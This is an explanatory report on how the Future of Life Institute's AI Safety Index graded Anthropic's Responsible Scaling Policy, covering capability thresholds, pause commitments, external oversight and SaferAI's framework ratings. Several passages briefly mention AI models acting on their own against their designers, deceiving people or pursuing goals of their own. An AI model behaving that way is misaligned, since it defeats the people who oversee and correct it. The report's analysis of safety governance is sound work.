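# How the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index Graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

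## What Anthropic's policy promises and how the index produces a grade

In the AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts gives letter grades to companies that build general-purpose AI systems. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published the first edition in December 2024 and the second in July 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received the highest overall grade in both. The panel's evidence included Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a public document that ties the training and release of its models to safeguards that grow stricter as the models become more capable. Anthropic adopted the policy unilaterally, and its executives decide whether a model meets the terms, so a grade for the policy is largely a judgement about how far outsiders can rely on it.

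### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Its commitments covered only catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) wrote that such harm could come from people misusing a model, for instance to build a biological weapon, or from a model acting on its own against its designers' intentions.

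Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, commits the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safety and security measures keep the risk below acceptable levels. This central promise has the same wording in both versions that the index panels graded. Anthropic uses capability thresholds and AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to apply it, without putting a number on "acceptable". A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which the existing safeguards no longer suffice. An ASL is a numbered tier of safeguards, and each threshold specifies the tier required for a model that reaches it. Every tier includes deployment safeguards against misuse by people with access to the model and security safeguards against theft of the model itself.

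A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for example, when it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The 2024 policy compares what an attacker with money, up to a year and no specialist expertise could do with full access to the model to what the same attacker could do with the online resources of 2023.

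Below that threshold, ASL-2 is enough. It includes rules on use, training that makes the model less willing to help with harm, rewards for people who report ways around its refusals, and security that should stop most opportunistic thieves. Above the threshold, Anthropic must move to ASL-3, which requires deployment safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse and strong protection of the model's weights against non-state attackers. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run it.

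Anthropic does the testing itself, in stages. It first runs a quick check on whether a model is notably more capable than the last one that went through full testing. A model meets this standard after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods. In full testing, Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must act as though the model has crossed the threshold. It then applies ASL-3 and tests again to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4.

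If the safeguards are not ready in time, Anthropic must hold back training or release until they are. In its 2023 statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described this commitment to a conditional pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. It loosened the commitment in 2026.

In July 2025, the second panel judged version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called the weapons threshold described above "CBRN-3" and added a higher one, "CBRN-4", for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It also split the threshold for automated AI research in two. Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 but had not yet defined ASL-4. Neither version set a threshold for cyberattacks, and Anthropic committed only to keep studying the danger.

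Other companies have since written similar policies, which this report calls safety frameworks. Much of the impetus came from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each signatory pledged to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to state in it which severe risks it would consider intolerable. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those limits.

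These pledges were voluntary too. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, the nonprofit that first proposed such policies in 2023, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. The Seoul text gave FLI a standard that the companies had publicly accepted, and FLI's first grading sheet on safety frameworks opens with that text.

### From evidence to a letter

FLI's staff assemble the evidence, and the reviewers assign the grades. The evidence covers six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and a sixth on transparency that FLI renamed "information sharing" in 2025. Each domain contains indicators, which are single items of evidence such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its models. The two editions, Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and *AI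 Safety Index* (2025), differ in size.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RSP version | October 2024 | 2.2 (May 2025) |
| Companies | 6 | 7 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 |
| Evidence gathered | 14 May to 27 November 2024 | 24 March to 24 June 2025 |
| Survey questions | 85 | 34 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 |

Most of the evidence is public: policies, research papers, the technical documents that companies release with their models, news reports and test results from other organisations. FLI also sends companies a survey in which they can disclose more. In 2024 Anthropic only pointed FLI to material it had already published, and in 2025 it did not respond. In the first edition, companies that did not engage with the survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain. The second edition had no such deduction, but it included survey completion as an indicator under information sharing.

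FLI arranges its findings into grading sheets, one for each domain, with the companies side by side and links to the original sources. The 2024 sheet condensed Anthropic's policy to about a page of summary and quotation, spread over several tables. Reviewers could follow the links, and FLI invited them to use their own knowledge too. Each reviewer then gives each company a letter grade from A+ to F for the whole domain and may add a short justification. Reviewers don't score the indicators individually, and FLI doesn't set weights for them, so a reviewer who thinks enforcement matters more than the wording of thresholds can grade accordingly.

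Every sheet also has a written grading scale, which is meant to make reviewers judge companies against an absolute standard rather than simply rank them. FLI rewrote the scale for safety frameworks between editions. In 2024, a C or better required some form of external oversight, meaning that people outside the company check whether it follows its framework. The 2025 scale doesn't have this condition and depends only on how confident a reviewer is that the framework would prevent a catastrophe. A reviewer who thought Anthropic's oversight too weak for a C in December 2024 could therefore have given the company a C in July 2025 without changing their opinion of its policy, so comparing the two grades requires some caution.

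Not every reviewer grades every domain. In 2024 at least four reviewers graded each domain, and in 2025 FLI assigned domains by expertise. If one member of a four-person panel changes a grade by a full letter, the average moves by a quarter of a point, which is most of the distance between a D+ and a C-.

FLI turns letters into numbers with the scale that American universities use for grade averages:

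| A+ | A | A- | B+ | B | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ | D | D- | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 |

FLI averages the reviewers' numbers to get a company's score for each domain, then averages the six equally weighted domain scores to get its overall score. It converts scores to letters by rounding down to the nearest grade boundary. In 2024, Google DeepMind's overall score of 1.55 counted as a D+, even though it was closer to a C- (1.7) than to a D+.

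Anthropic's domain scores that year were 2.67 for risk assessment, 2.83 for current harms, 1.67 for safety frameworks, 1.57 for existential safety, 2.42 for governance and 1.63 for transparency. They average 2.13, a C. Because each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, raising the safety frameworks score by a full letter would have added only about 0.17, leaving Anthropic just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to what the panel thought of the policy.

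### Where the policy enters the grades

The index does not grade the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) separately. The closest grade is for safety frameworks, a domain that covers the companies' published frameworks, including Anthropic's RSP. In 2024, FLI staff summarised the RSP for the panel under eight headings, including thresholds, conditional pauses and provisions meant to make the company comply. In 2025, FLI took the evidence for this domain from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates safety frameworks item by item, and told reviewers that the section left out other documents, such as technical reports on individual models.

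The RSP also appears elsewhere on the sheets. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute cited it under risk assessment for Anthropic's commitment to forecast whether further training would push a model over a threshold. The institute also cited it under governance, for the role it gives the board and the staff member responsible for carrying it out, and reviewers counted it in Anthropic's favour there. The second edition lists it under existential safety, as one of the documents that make up Anthropic's strategy for systems that match or exceed human abilities. A reviewer who thought well of the RSP may therefore have raised Anthropic's grade in several domains. Reviewers give one letter per domain, so readers can't use the published figures to separate the RSP's effect from that of everything else on the sheet.

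### Who runs the index, and its stated limits

*AI Safety Index Released* (Hardin, 2024), the press release for the first edition, described FLI as the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, founded in 2014 and employing more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe. FLI is also an advocate, and takes public positions on the conduct of the industry it arranges to have graded. More recent items on the same web page include a September 2026 forum, which FLI sponsored with six governments and others, where ministers called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons. That month FLI also pressed world leaders for practical steps to rein in the race to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability. In June 2026 it responded to a warning from Anthropic about self-improving AI by declaring that "a runaway to superintelligence" was approaching.

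FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, invited the first panel, and most of those reviewers stayed for the second. FLI bases its case for their independence on whom it chose. The reviewers were volunteers, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) explains that FLI recruited from academia rather than industry to reduce conflicts of interest. They included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. FLI also publishes the grading sheets in full, so anyone can check what information the panel was given.

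FLI's screening is a reasonable defence against reviewers who might grade too kindly because they have jobs or money at stake in an AI company. FLI does not claim to have screened for people who share its own outlook, and some of the reviewers do advocacy themselves. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI, partly through advocacy. FLI also chooses the indicators and writes the scales.

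The effect is probably larger on the companies' grades than on their ranking. A reviewer who already considers catastrophe likely will have less confidence that any framework can prevent it, and would mark down both OpenAI and Anthropic. The governance domain is more susceptible to it, because the 2025 panel gave significant weight in that domain to whether a company had lobbied for or against AI regulation, and Anthropic did well on that measure.

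The Future of Life Institute is fairly open about the index's other weaknesses. It relies mainly on public information, so it often cannot tell a company that does little from one that discloses little. It also cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that they are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". The RSP's text is public, so reviewers can judge its promises as well as anyone. It is much harder to see from outside whether Anthropic keeps those promises, and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic itself.

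FLI also acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds influence their assessments and that letting reviewers weight the indicators themselves may produce inconsistencies. It keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only the averages, so a score of 2.0 could mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether reviewers with a record of advocacy graded more harshly than the rest.

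## December 2024: a D+ for the safety framework

On the seven-member panel for the first edition, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, David Krueger and Sneha Revanur served with Jessica Newman, who directs the AI Security Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Tegan Maharaj, who studies responsible AI development at HEC Montréal. Anthropic came first with a C, and no other company got more than a D+. The Future of Life Institute published these grades:

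| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Zhipu AI | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C | C | D+ | F | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C+ | D+ | D+ | D | D |
| Safety frameworks | D+ (1.67) | D- (0.80) | D- (0.90) | F (0.35) | F (0.35) | F (0.35) |
| Existential safety | D+ | D | D- | F | F | F |
| Governance | C+ | D+ | D+ | D | F | D- |
| Transparency | D+ | D | D- | C | C | F |
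| Overall | C (2.13) | D+ (1.55) | D+ (1.32) | D (1.11) | D- (0.75) | F (0.65) |

Anthropic had the highest score in every domain except transparency, where xAI and Zhipu AI, the only companies to fill in FLI's survey, did better. Its best grade was for current harms, where Claude led on the general safety benchmarks FLI used. Under risk assessment, reviewers praised Anthropic's work with national AI safety institutes. They thought its plans for superintelligent AI were weaker, because Anthropic understood technical problems such as deception by models but its approach was unlikely to prevent the major risks.

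Anthropic's score for safety frameworks was 0.03 short of a C-. It would have got the C- if one reviewer had graded it a single step higher, because one step adds at least 0.04 to the average even on a panel of seven. The reviewers also disagreed, since an average between D+ (1.3) and C- (1.7) requires at least one grade of C- or better and at least one of D+ or worse.

Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had not published a framework, and each scored 0.35. Some reviewers gave them more than an F, perhaps because all three had promised a framework at the Seoul summit and xAI told FLI that it was writing one. OpenAI, which had a framework, scored only 0.55 more than these three companies, while Anthropic scored 0.77 more than OpenAI. The panel apparently gave little credit for having a framework and much more for what was in it.

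### A scale that required outside oversight

The written scale for this domain combined protection and outside oversight in a single grade:

| Grade | Protection | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| A | Rigorously guarantees that risk stays socially acceptable | Robust enforcement that reliably ensures compliance |
| B | Protects society with a high degree of confidence | Robust oversight that ensures compliance |
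| C | Will probably protect society | Oversight that encourages compliance |
| D | Might protect society, or the framework is not yet published | None required |
| F | Cannot prevent unacceptable risk, or there is no plan for a framework | None required |

A company that policed itself could therefore hardly get above a D, however good its safeguards. FLI called the scale rough and didn't say how to grade a framework that deserved a C for protection but had weak outside oversight. Anthropic's framework was close to this case, so reviewers had to decide for themselves how to grade it.

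Some of the panelists would probably not have given any company an A. Better enforcement would not have answered Russell's objection, for example. He said in the press release by Hardin that nothing the companies were doing provided a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that the current approach to building AI might never allow one.

The panel generally judged the three published frameworks insufficient to protect the public from unacceptable risk but effective to some degree, which is close to the wording for a D. Reviewers considered Anthropic's the most comprehensive because it had more guidance on implementation, and its efforts at external oversight the best, "if still insufficient".

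### Who enforced the policy

Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic's own executives made the most important decisions. After full testing of a model, staff compiled the evidence in a report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, then made what Anthropic called the "ultimate determination" of whether the model was far enough below the threshold. They also decided whether the ASL-3 safeguards were adequate.

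Before releasing the model, the two executives had to send their decision and the evidence to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they did not need approval from either. The trust's five members have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can appoint and remove a growing share of the board, eventually a majority, but it had no veto over a particular release. FLI counted only one of the four directors as independent.

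Staff could also report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, anonymously if they wished. Anthropic would have a way to take reports about the officer's own conduct to the board. It promised to protect people who made reports from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a company, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic had previously included such terms in severance agreements and had begun to remove them. The promise about non-disparagement was probably the most useful to outsiders, who would otherwise have had little chance of hearing about a breach that executives wanted to keep quiet.

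Most of Anthropic's commitments to people outside the company were to give them information. It promised to publish summaries of its reports when it released a model, and to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. It also promised to consult outside experts while developing and running its assessments, but said only that it "may" ask for their views before a final decision.

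The nearest thing to an audit was a third-party review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could check that the executives had received a report on a model and passed it to the board, but not whether they were right to conclude that the model couldn't help someone build a biological weapon.

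A literal reading of the scale would have allowed a C for this, since an annual review is outside oversight that encourages compliance. The argument for a D is that the review would not cover the judgements that safety depends on. Several reviewers leaned towards that view, stressing that without robust external review, nobody could trust safety frameworks to report risk levels accurately. Maharaj told TIME that it is easy to be "misled by having good intentions if nobody's holding you accountable", and called for independent oversight instead of reliance on companies' in-house tests.

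The reviewers had no example of Anthropic misreporting a risk. FLI's evidence on whether companies had kept their public commitments listed possible lapses by OpenAI and Meta but none by Anthropic. All of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2, so it had not yet had to make the expensive decisions under its policy. The reviewers were concerned that the people who would judge whether a model had crossed a threshold worked for the company that would lose money if it had.

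The October 2024 revision strengthened that concern. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic fixed its tests in advance and the board approved them. The revision instead required Anthropic to make a convincing case, from all the available evidence, that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic had reasonable grounds for the change, since its most accurate tests changed often and fixed tests could miss new dangers. But outsiders can compare a test result with a pass mark much more easily than they can assess a general argument, particularly when they see only a summary of it.

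One reviewer wanted clearer thresholds and a more precise definition of a catastrophe. The policy's text supports this criticism, since the 2024 version omitted the figures for deaths and economic damage given in the 2023 version. Anthropic also acknowledged that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for weapons. It kept a more detailed list of worrying capabilities, which it considered too sensitive to publish but planned to share with organizations such as government AI safety institutes.

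The policy only required Anthropic to take account of outside test results when they were available, but in practice Anthropic had already gone further. The British and American safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, with its safeguards in place, and published a detailed report. The panel praised this cooperation under risk assessment, so it may have done little to raise the safety frameworks grade.

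### If the safeguards were not ready

The policy was most detailed about what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were in place. The company had to act "promptly" to reduce the risk to acceptable levels, starting with interim measures. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve any measure that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but was faster or simpler. For a model already in use, Anthropic might block some answers or switch to a less capable model for questions in a dangerous field. It might also move the model's weights to an isolated network to protect them. If several measures were safe enough, it would choose the one that changed the least for customers.

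If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would have to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold. If the problem was security, it would delete the model's weights. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need to do either.

Anthropic also would not train any model at least as capable as the one that required ASL-3 security until that security was in place, and it would pause any training run that reached that level. Training could continue before the safeguards against misuse were ready. This makes some sense, because the public can't misuse an unreleased model, but a thief could steal it.

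According to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers found that none of the frameworks defined conditional pauses in enough detail. This seems a little harsh on Anthropic, which had set out what it would restrict and in what order. But the policy gave no deadline beyond "promptly", and it did not require an outsider to confirm that an interim measure was as good as ASL-3. Anthropic also had not yet written the ASL-4 thresholds it would need for its follow-up tests.

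A reviewer suggested that outside events and expert opinion should also be able to trigger a pause. Anthropic's triggers depended on its own assessment, and the policy mentioned outside events mainly as a reason to relax its requirements. In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, because the risk Anthropic added would be small by comparison. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

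This exception is important for a company with several close competitors because it could apply when the pressure to keep going was strongest. FLI's summary for the panel omitted it, so a reviewer who relied on the summary could have thought the commitment was firmer than it was.

Anthropic has since replaced this text, and version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, according to Anthropic.

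### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. OpenAI rated its models' risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It could release a model only if the risk was medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing it only if the risk was high or lower.

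OpenAI's rules were simpler than Anthropic's, and they covered cyberattacks, for which Anthropic had set no threshold. But they limited development only above a "high" rating, so OpenAI could still make a model more capable when it could already find ways to break into well-defended systems without human help.

OpenAI also gave its board more power than Anthropic did. OpenAI's chief executive could overrule the internal safety advisers, but the board could reverse the decision, while Anthropic's board only had to be told. OpenAI also promised to have qualified outsiders audit its test results by reproducing them or checking the methods. On paper this was a stronger check than Anthropic's annual review because it addressed whether the results were right. But OpenAI left the timing of the audits to its safety advisers, chief executive and board.

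The two texts therefore don't clearly show that Anthropic had the best external oversight. Reviewers may have doubted that OpenAI would follow its framework. FLI told them that the framework was officially a "beta" and that it was unclear whether OpenAI had fully implemented it. The evidence on governance also included the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days as board members left. Reviewers may therefore have given little weight to a board's right to overrule the chief executive.

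Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set seven thresholds across four areas, more than Anthropic's policy, but said much less about enforcement. If a model reached the warning level before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it did not have to pause. FLI found no internal measures in the framework to make the company comply. On outside involvement, Google DeepMind said only that it was exploring when to alert other organisations and how to bring in independent experts. It aimed to have the framework working by early 2025.

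Reviewers said neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's was detailed enough for outsiders to judge whether it would work. OpenAI scored only 0.10 more than Google DeepMind, despite its promise of audits and its board's power to intervene. Anthropic's larger lead probably came more from its detailed instructions than from its outside oversight.

### Credit for governance, and Anthropic's response

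The policy did better in the governance domain, where Anthropic got a C+. Reviewers noted the "considerable care" that its founders had put into a structure that makes the company more likely to prioritise safety. Much of the evidence was the same as for safety frameworks, including the Responsible Scaling Officer, the reports to the board and the channel for anonymous complaints. But for a C, the governance scale required only "considerable efforts" to guide the company towards public safety. It did not require outside checks on the results, so internal arrangements could earn more credit.

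Anthropic said little in response to the index. FLI's survey asked whether each company was prepared to pause development if the risk of a global catastrophe became too high and, if so, what probability of catastrophe it would accept before pausing. Anthropic replied by emailing a list of links that began with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave no such probability. After FLI published the grades, TIME asked Anthropic for comment and did not get a reply.

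## July 2025: a C, with OpenAI close behind

FLI published the second edition of the index on 17 July 2025. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C, but OpenAI rose faster, from D- to C, and almost caught up. Six reviewers took part. Bengio had stepped back because of other commitments, and Kasirzadeh had paused her work on the index after a family emergency. The one newcomer, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, runs a research group at MIT on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. FLI also added a seventh company, the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Future of Life Institute published these grades and scores:

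| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Zhipu AI | xAI | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ (2.5) | C- (1.8) | C (2.2) | F (0.35) | F (0) | D (1.0) | F (0) |
| Current harms | B- (2.8) | C+ (2.5) | B (3.0) | D (1.0) | D+ (1.5) | D+ (1.65) | D- (0.85) |
| Safety frameworks | C (2.15) | D+ (1.5) | C (2.0) | F (0) | D+ (1.5) | D+ (1.5) | F (0) |
| Existential safety | D (1.0) | D- (0.77) | F (0.67) | F (0) | F (0.23) | F (0.33) | F (0) |
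| Governance | A- (3.7) | D (1.0) | C- (1.7) | D+ (1.35) | C- (1.85) | D- (0.85) | D+ (1.35) |
| Information sharing | A- (3.7) | B (3.0) | B (3.0) | D (1.0) | C+ (2.3) | D (1.0) | F (0) |
| Overall | C+ (2.64) | C- (1.76) | C (2.10) | F (0.62) | D (1.23) | D (1.06) | F (0.37) |

OpenAI barely earned its C for safety frameworks. Its score of 2.0 is the lowest that counts as a C, so it would have received a C- if one reviewer had graded it a single step lower. Anthropic led by only 0.15, down from 0.77 in December 2024. A lead of 0.15 would result if half the reviewers gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, and the other half graded the two companies the same.

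### Where Anthropic's overall lead came from

Anthropic finished 0.54 ahead of OpenAI overall, but its policy contributed little to that lead. The six domains were weighted equally, so Anthropic's 0.15 lead on frameworks added only 0.025 to its overall lead, while governance added 0.33 and information sharing 0.12. Anthropic would still have had a C+ if the two companies had tied on frameworks. In the first edition, frameworks supplied 0.13 of an overall lead of 0.81, a larger but still small share.

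Reviewers gave Anthropic an A- for governance mainly because of its legal structure and its lobbying. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to reduce the pressure for short-term profit. Anthropic had partly endorsed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and opposed a federal override of state AI laws. OpenAI lost marks for lobbying against SB 1047 and the EU's AI Act, and for its plan to move away from its original nonprofit structure.

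FLI recommended that Anthropic publish its full whistleblowing policy. Only OpenAI had done so, after the press reported on its restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Without Anthropic's full policy, outsiders could not judge how well the RSP's promises would protect staff who reported breaches.

Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.51 between the editions. Information sharing added 0.35, governance 0.21 and frameworks 0.08, while a lower score for existential safety subtracted about 0.10.

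### SaferAI's ratings

In place of the summaries that FLI staff wrote in 2024, reviewers now had SaferAI's ratings of each framework on 66 criteria, with links to the supporting quotations. SaferAI scores each criterion from 0 to 100% and groups the criteria into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** whether the company covers the known dangers, looks for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
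- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** whether it states how much risk it will tolerate and turns that into measurable thresholds.
- **Risk treatment:** whether its safeguards are well defined and it keeps checking that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and what the company discloses.

SaferAI mainly looks for pairs of indicators. One shows how dangerous a model is becoming, and the other shows how well the safeguards must work once the danger reaches a given level. Anthropic's capability thresholds and AI Safety Levels are one such pair.

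SaferAI updates its scores continually, and FLI used those of 24 June 2025:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 28% | 27% | 17% | 33% | 5% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 26% | 34% | 31% | 36% | 31% |
| Risk treatment | 40% | 36% | 23% | 19% | 18% |
| Risk governance | 48% | 38% | 16% | 15% | 23% |
| Total | 36% | 34% | 22% | 26% | 19% |

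Anthropic did best on the practical side. It scored 100% on the two criteria for stating how often it would test its models, and no other company scored above 25% on either. It did worst on defining how much risk is too much. It scored zero on both criteria for setting a risk tolerance at least partly in numbers, while xAI, which had only a draft framework, scored 75% and 50%. Anthropic also scored zero for open-ended searches for unknown risks.

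Several criteria concern whether anyone could hold a company to its framework:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy to halt development if safeguards fall short | 50% | 25% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| External auditors | 75% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Outside verification of security measures | 25% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside verification of deployment safeguards | 10% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
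| Management risk committee that meets regularly | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Board committee overseeing risk decisions | 25% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Culture in which staff speak up | 90% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 75% |

The criterion for external auditors concerns whether a company involves them, not what they may examine. This helps explain Anthropic's 75%, which looks generous given that its annual outside review covered only whether it had followed procedure. Anthropic also expected its ASL-3 security audits to include independent checks of its threat assessments and break-in tests by outside experts. The two rows on outside verification are closer to what the panel cared about, and Anthropic scored much lower on them.

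The halt policy criterion makes up only about 3% of SaferAI's total, so a company could promise almost nothing about pausing and still rank well. The criterion is a fifth of a group that makes up 65% of one dimension, and that dimension is a quarter of the total. Meta's 40-point advantage over Anthropic on this criterion was therefore worth little more than one point overall.

Anthropic's ten-point lead over OpenAI on governance is also weaker evidence of enforceability than it looks, because about half of it comes from the criteria on culture, where the gap was widest on whether staff speak up. OpenAI did better on formal internal checks, including a board committee, a committee that advises management on risk, and people whose job is to challenge decisions. Anthropic did better on having a senior officer responsible for risk and an oversight body outside the board.

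One reviewer put more weight on treatment and governance because, if nobody has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". Averaging only those two dimensions gives Anthropic 44% and OpenAI 37%, while Meta falls to 17%, behind Google DeepMind and xAI. This may be why the panel gave Meta the same 1.5 as Google DeepMind and xAI, even though Meta was third in SaferAI's ratings and far ahead on the halt policy.

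### What the reviewers concluded

FLI's new scale had five levels of confidence:

| Grade | Confidence that the framework prevents catastrophic risks |
|---|---|
| A | Virtually guaranteed |
| B | High |
| C | Moderate |
| D | Low |
| F | Very low, or no framework exists |

The panel concluded that no company could be trusted with high confidence to prevent catastrophic risks, which generally rules out a B. Reviewers praised Anthropic's approach to identifying and mitigating risks and OpenAI's commitment to publishing its test results. They thought the frameworks were slowly improving but still lacked the governance needed to ensure companies would follow them when the stakes were high.

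They mainly criticized all the frameworks for covering too few risks. Anthropic's had thresholds only for weapons and automated AI research, and it left out highly persuasive models because Anthropic considered the danger too poorly understood. According to FLI's evidence on risk assessment, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 extensively for hacking ability but had no formal threshold to compare the results with, whereas OpenAI classified its o3 model's cybersecurity risk under its own framework.

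Reviewers were as dissatisfied with the conditional pauses as they had been in December. No company had defined concrete triggers that an outsider could verify, or a reliable way to enforce a pause. Reviewers also called the lack of external oversight a fundamental weakness, although they gave Anthropic and OpenAI some credit for early efforts to involve outsiders.

A pause also depends on the company noticing that a model has become dangerous, and reviewers had doubts about that too. In the risk assessment domain, they found that no company had commissioned independent verification of its internal safety tests. Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators test for some risks but required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The reviewer who gave Anthropic the highest score of any company in that domain still had "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time".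 If she is right, Anthropic could follow its policy exactly and still fail to pause when it should.

SaferAI's own verdict on Anthropic was harsher than a C. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025), SaferAI rated twelve companies that summer and found risk management weak or very weak at all of them, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. FLI attributes the differences between SaferAI's scores and the panel's to the reviewers' weightings. Weighting can't fully explain them, because Anthropic's highest score on any of the four dimensions was 48%, and no weighting could raise its overall score above that. The panel probably also applied a more lenient standard.

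One of FLI's key findings was that OpenAI had "outlined a more robust risk management approach in its safety framework". FLI most likely meant more robust than Google DeepMind's, because the sentence appears under the heading that OpenAI took second place ahead of Google DeepMind. The grades and SaferAI's totals both support that comparison. The panel scored Anthropic slightly higher than OpenAI. Compared with Anthropic, the claim would hold for risk analysis and evaluation, where OpenAI led by eight points, but not for the framework as a whole.

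The Future of Life Institute concluded in a two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), that companies had abandoned earlier voluntary commitments and that legally binding oversight was necessary. The full report's examples include Zhipu AI, which had not published the framework it promised in Seoul, and OpenAI, which had not met its commitments to Superalignment, its research programme on controlling very advanced AI.

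### Whether the policy had improved

Anthropic revised its policy twice between the two editions, in ways it described as minor. Neither revision altered the parts that reviewers criticised most. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still made the decisions, the annual review still covered only procedure, and the rules on pausing stayed the same.

Version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, supplied the missing thresholds for ASL-4. The one for weapons, CBRN-4, covered models that could bring a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state bioweapons programme. Anthropic defined the two levels of automated AI research as follows:

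- **AI R&D-4:** a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This required ASL-3 security and a written case explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own.
- **AI R&D-5:** AI greatly speeds up progress, to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute in one year. At the average pace of 2018 to 2024, this would take two years. It required at least ASL-4 security.

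These definitions partly provided the clearer thresholds that a reviewer had asked for in December. But in the same version Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said in the policy's changelog that the promise added needless complexity, because dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels. It instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The summary of version 2.1 on Anthropic's website mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

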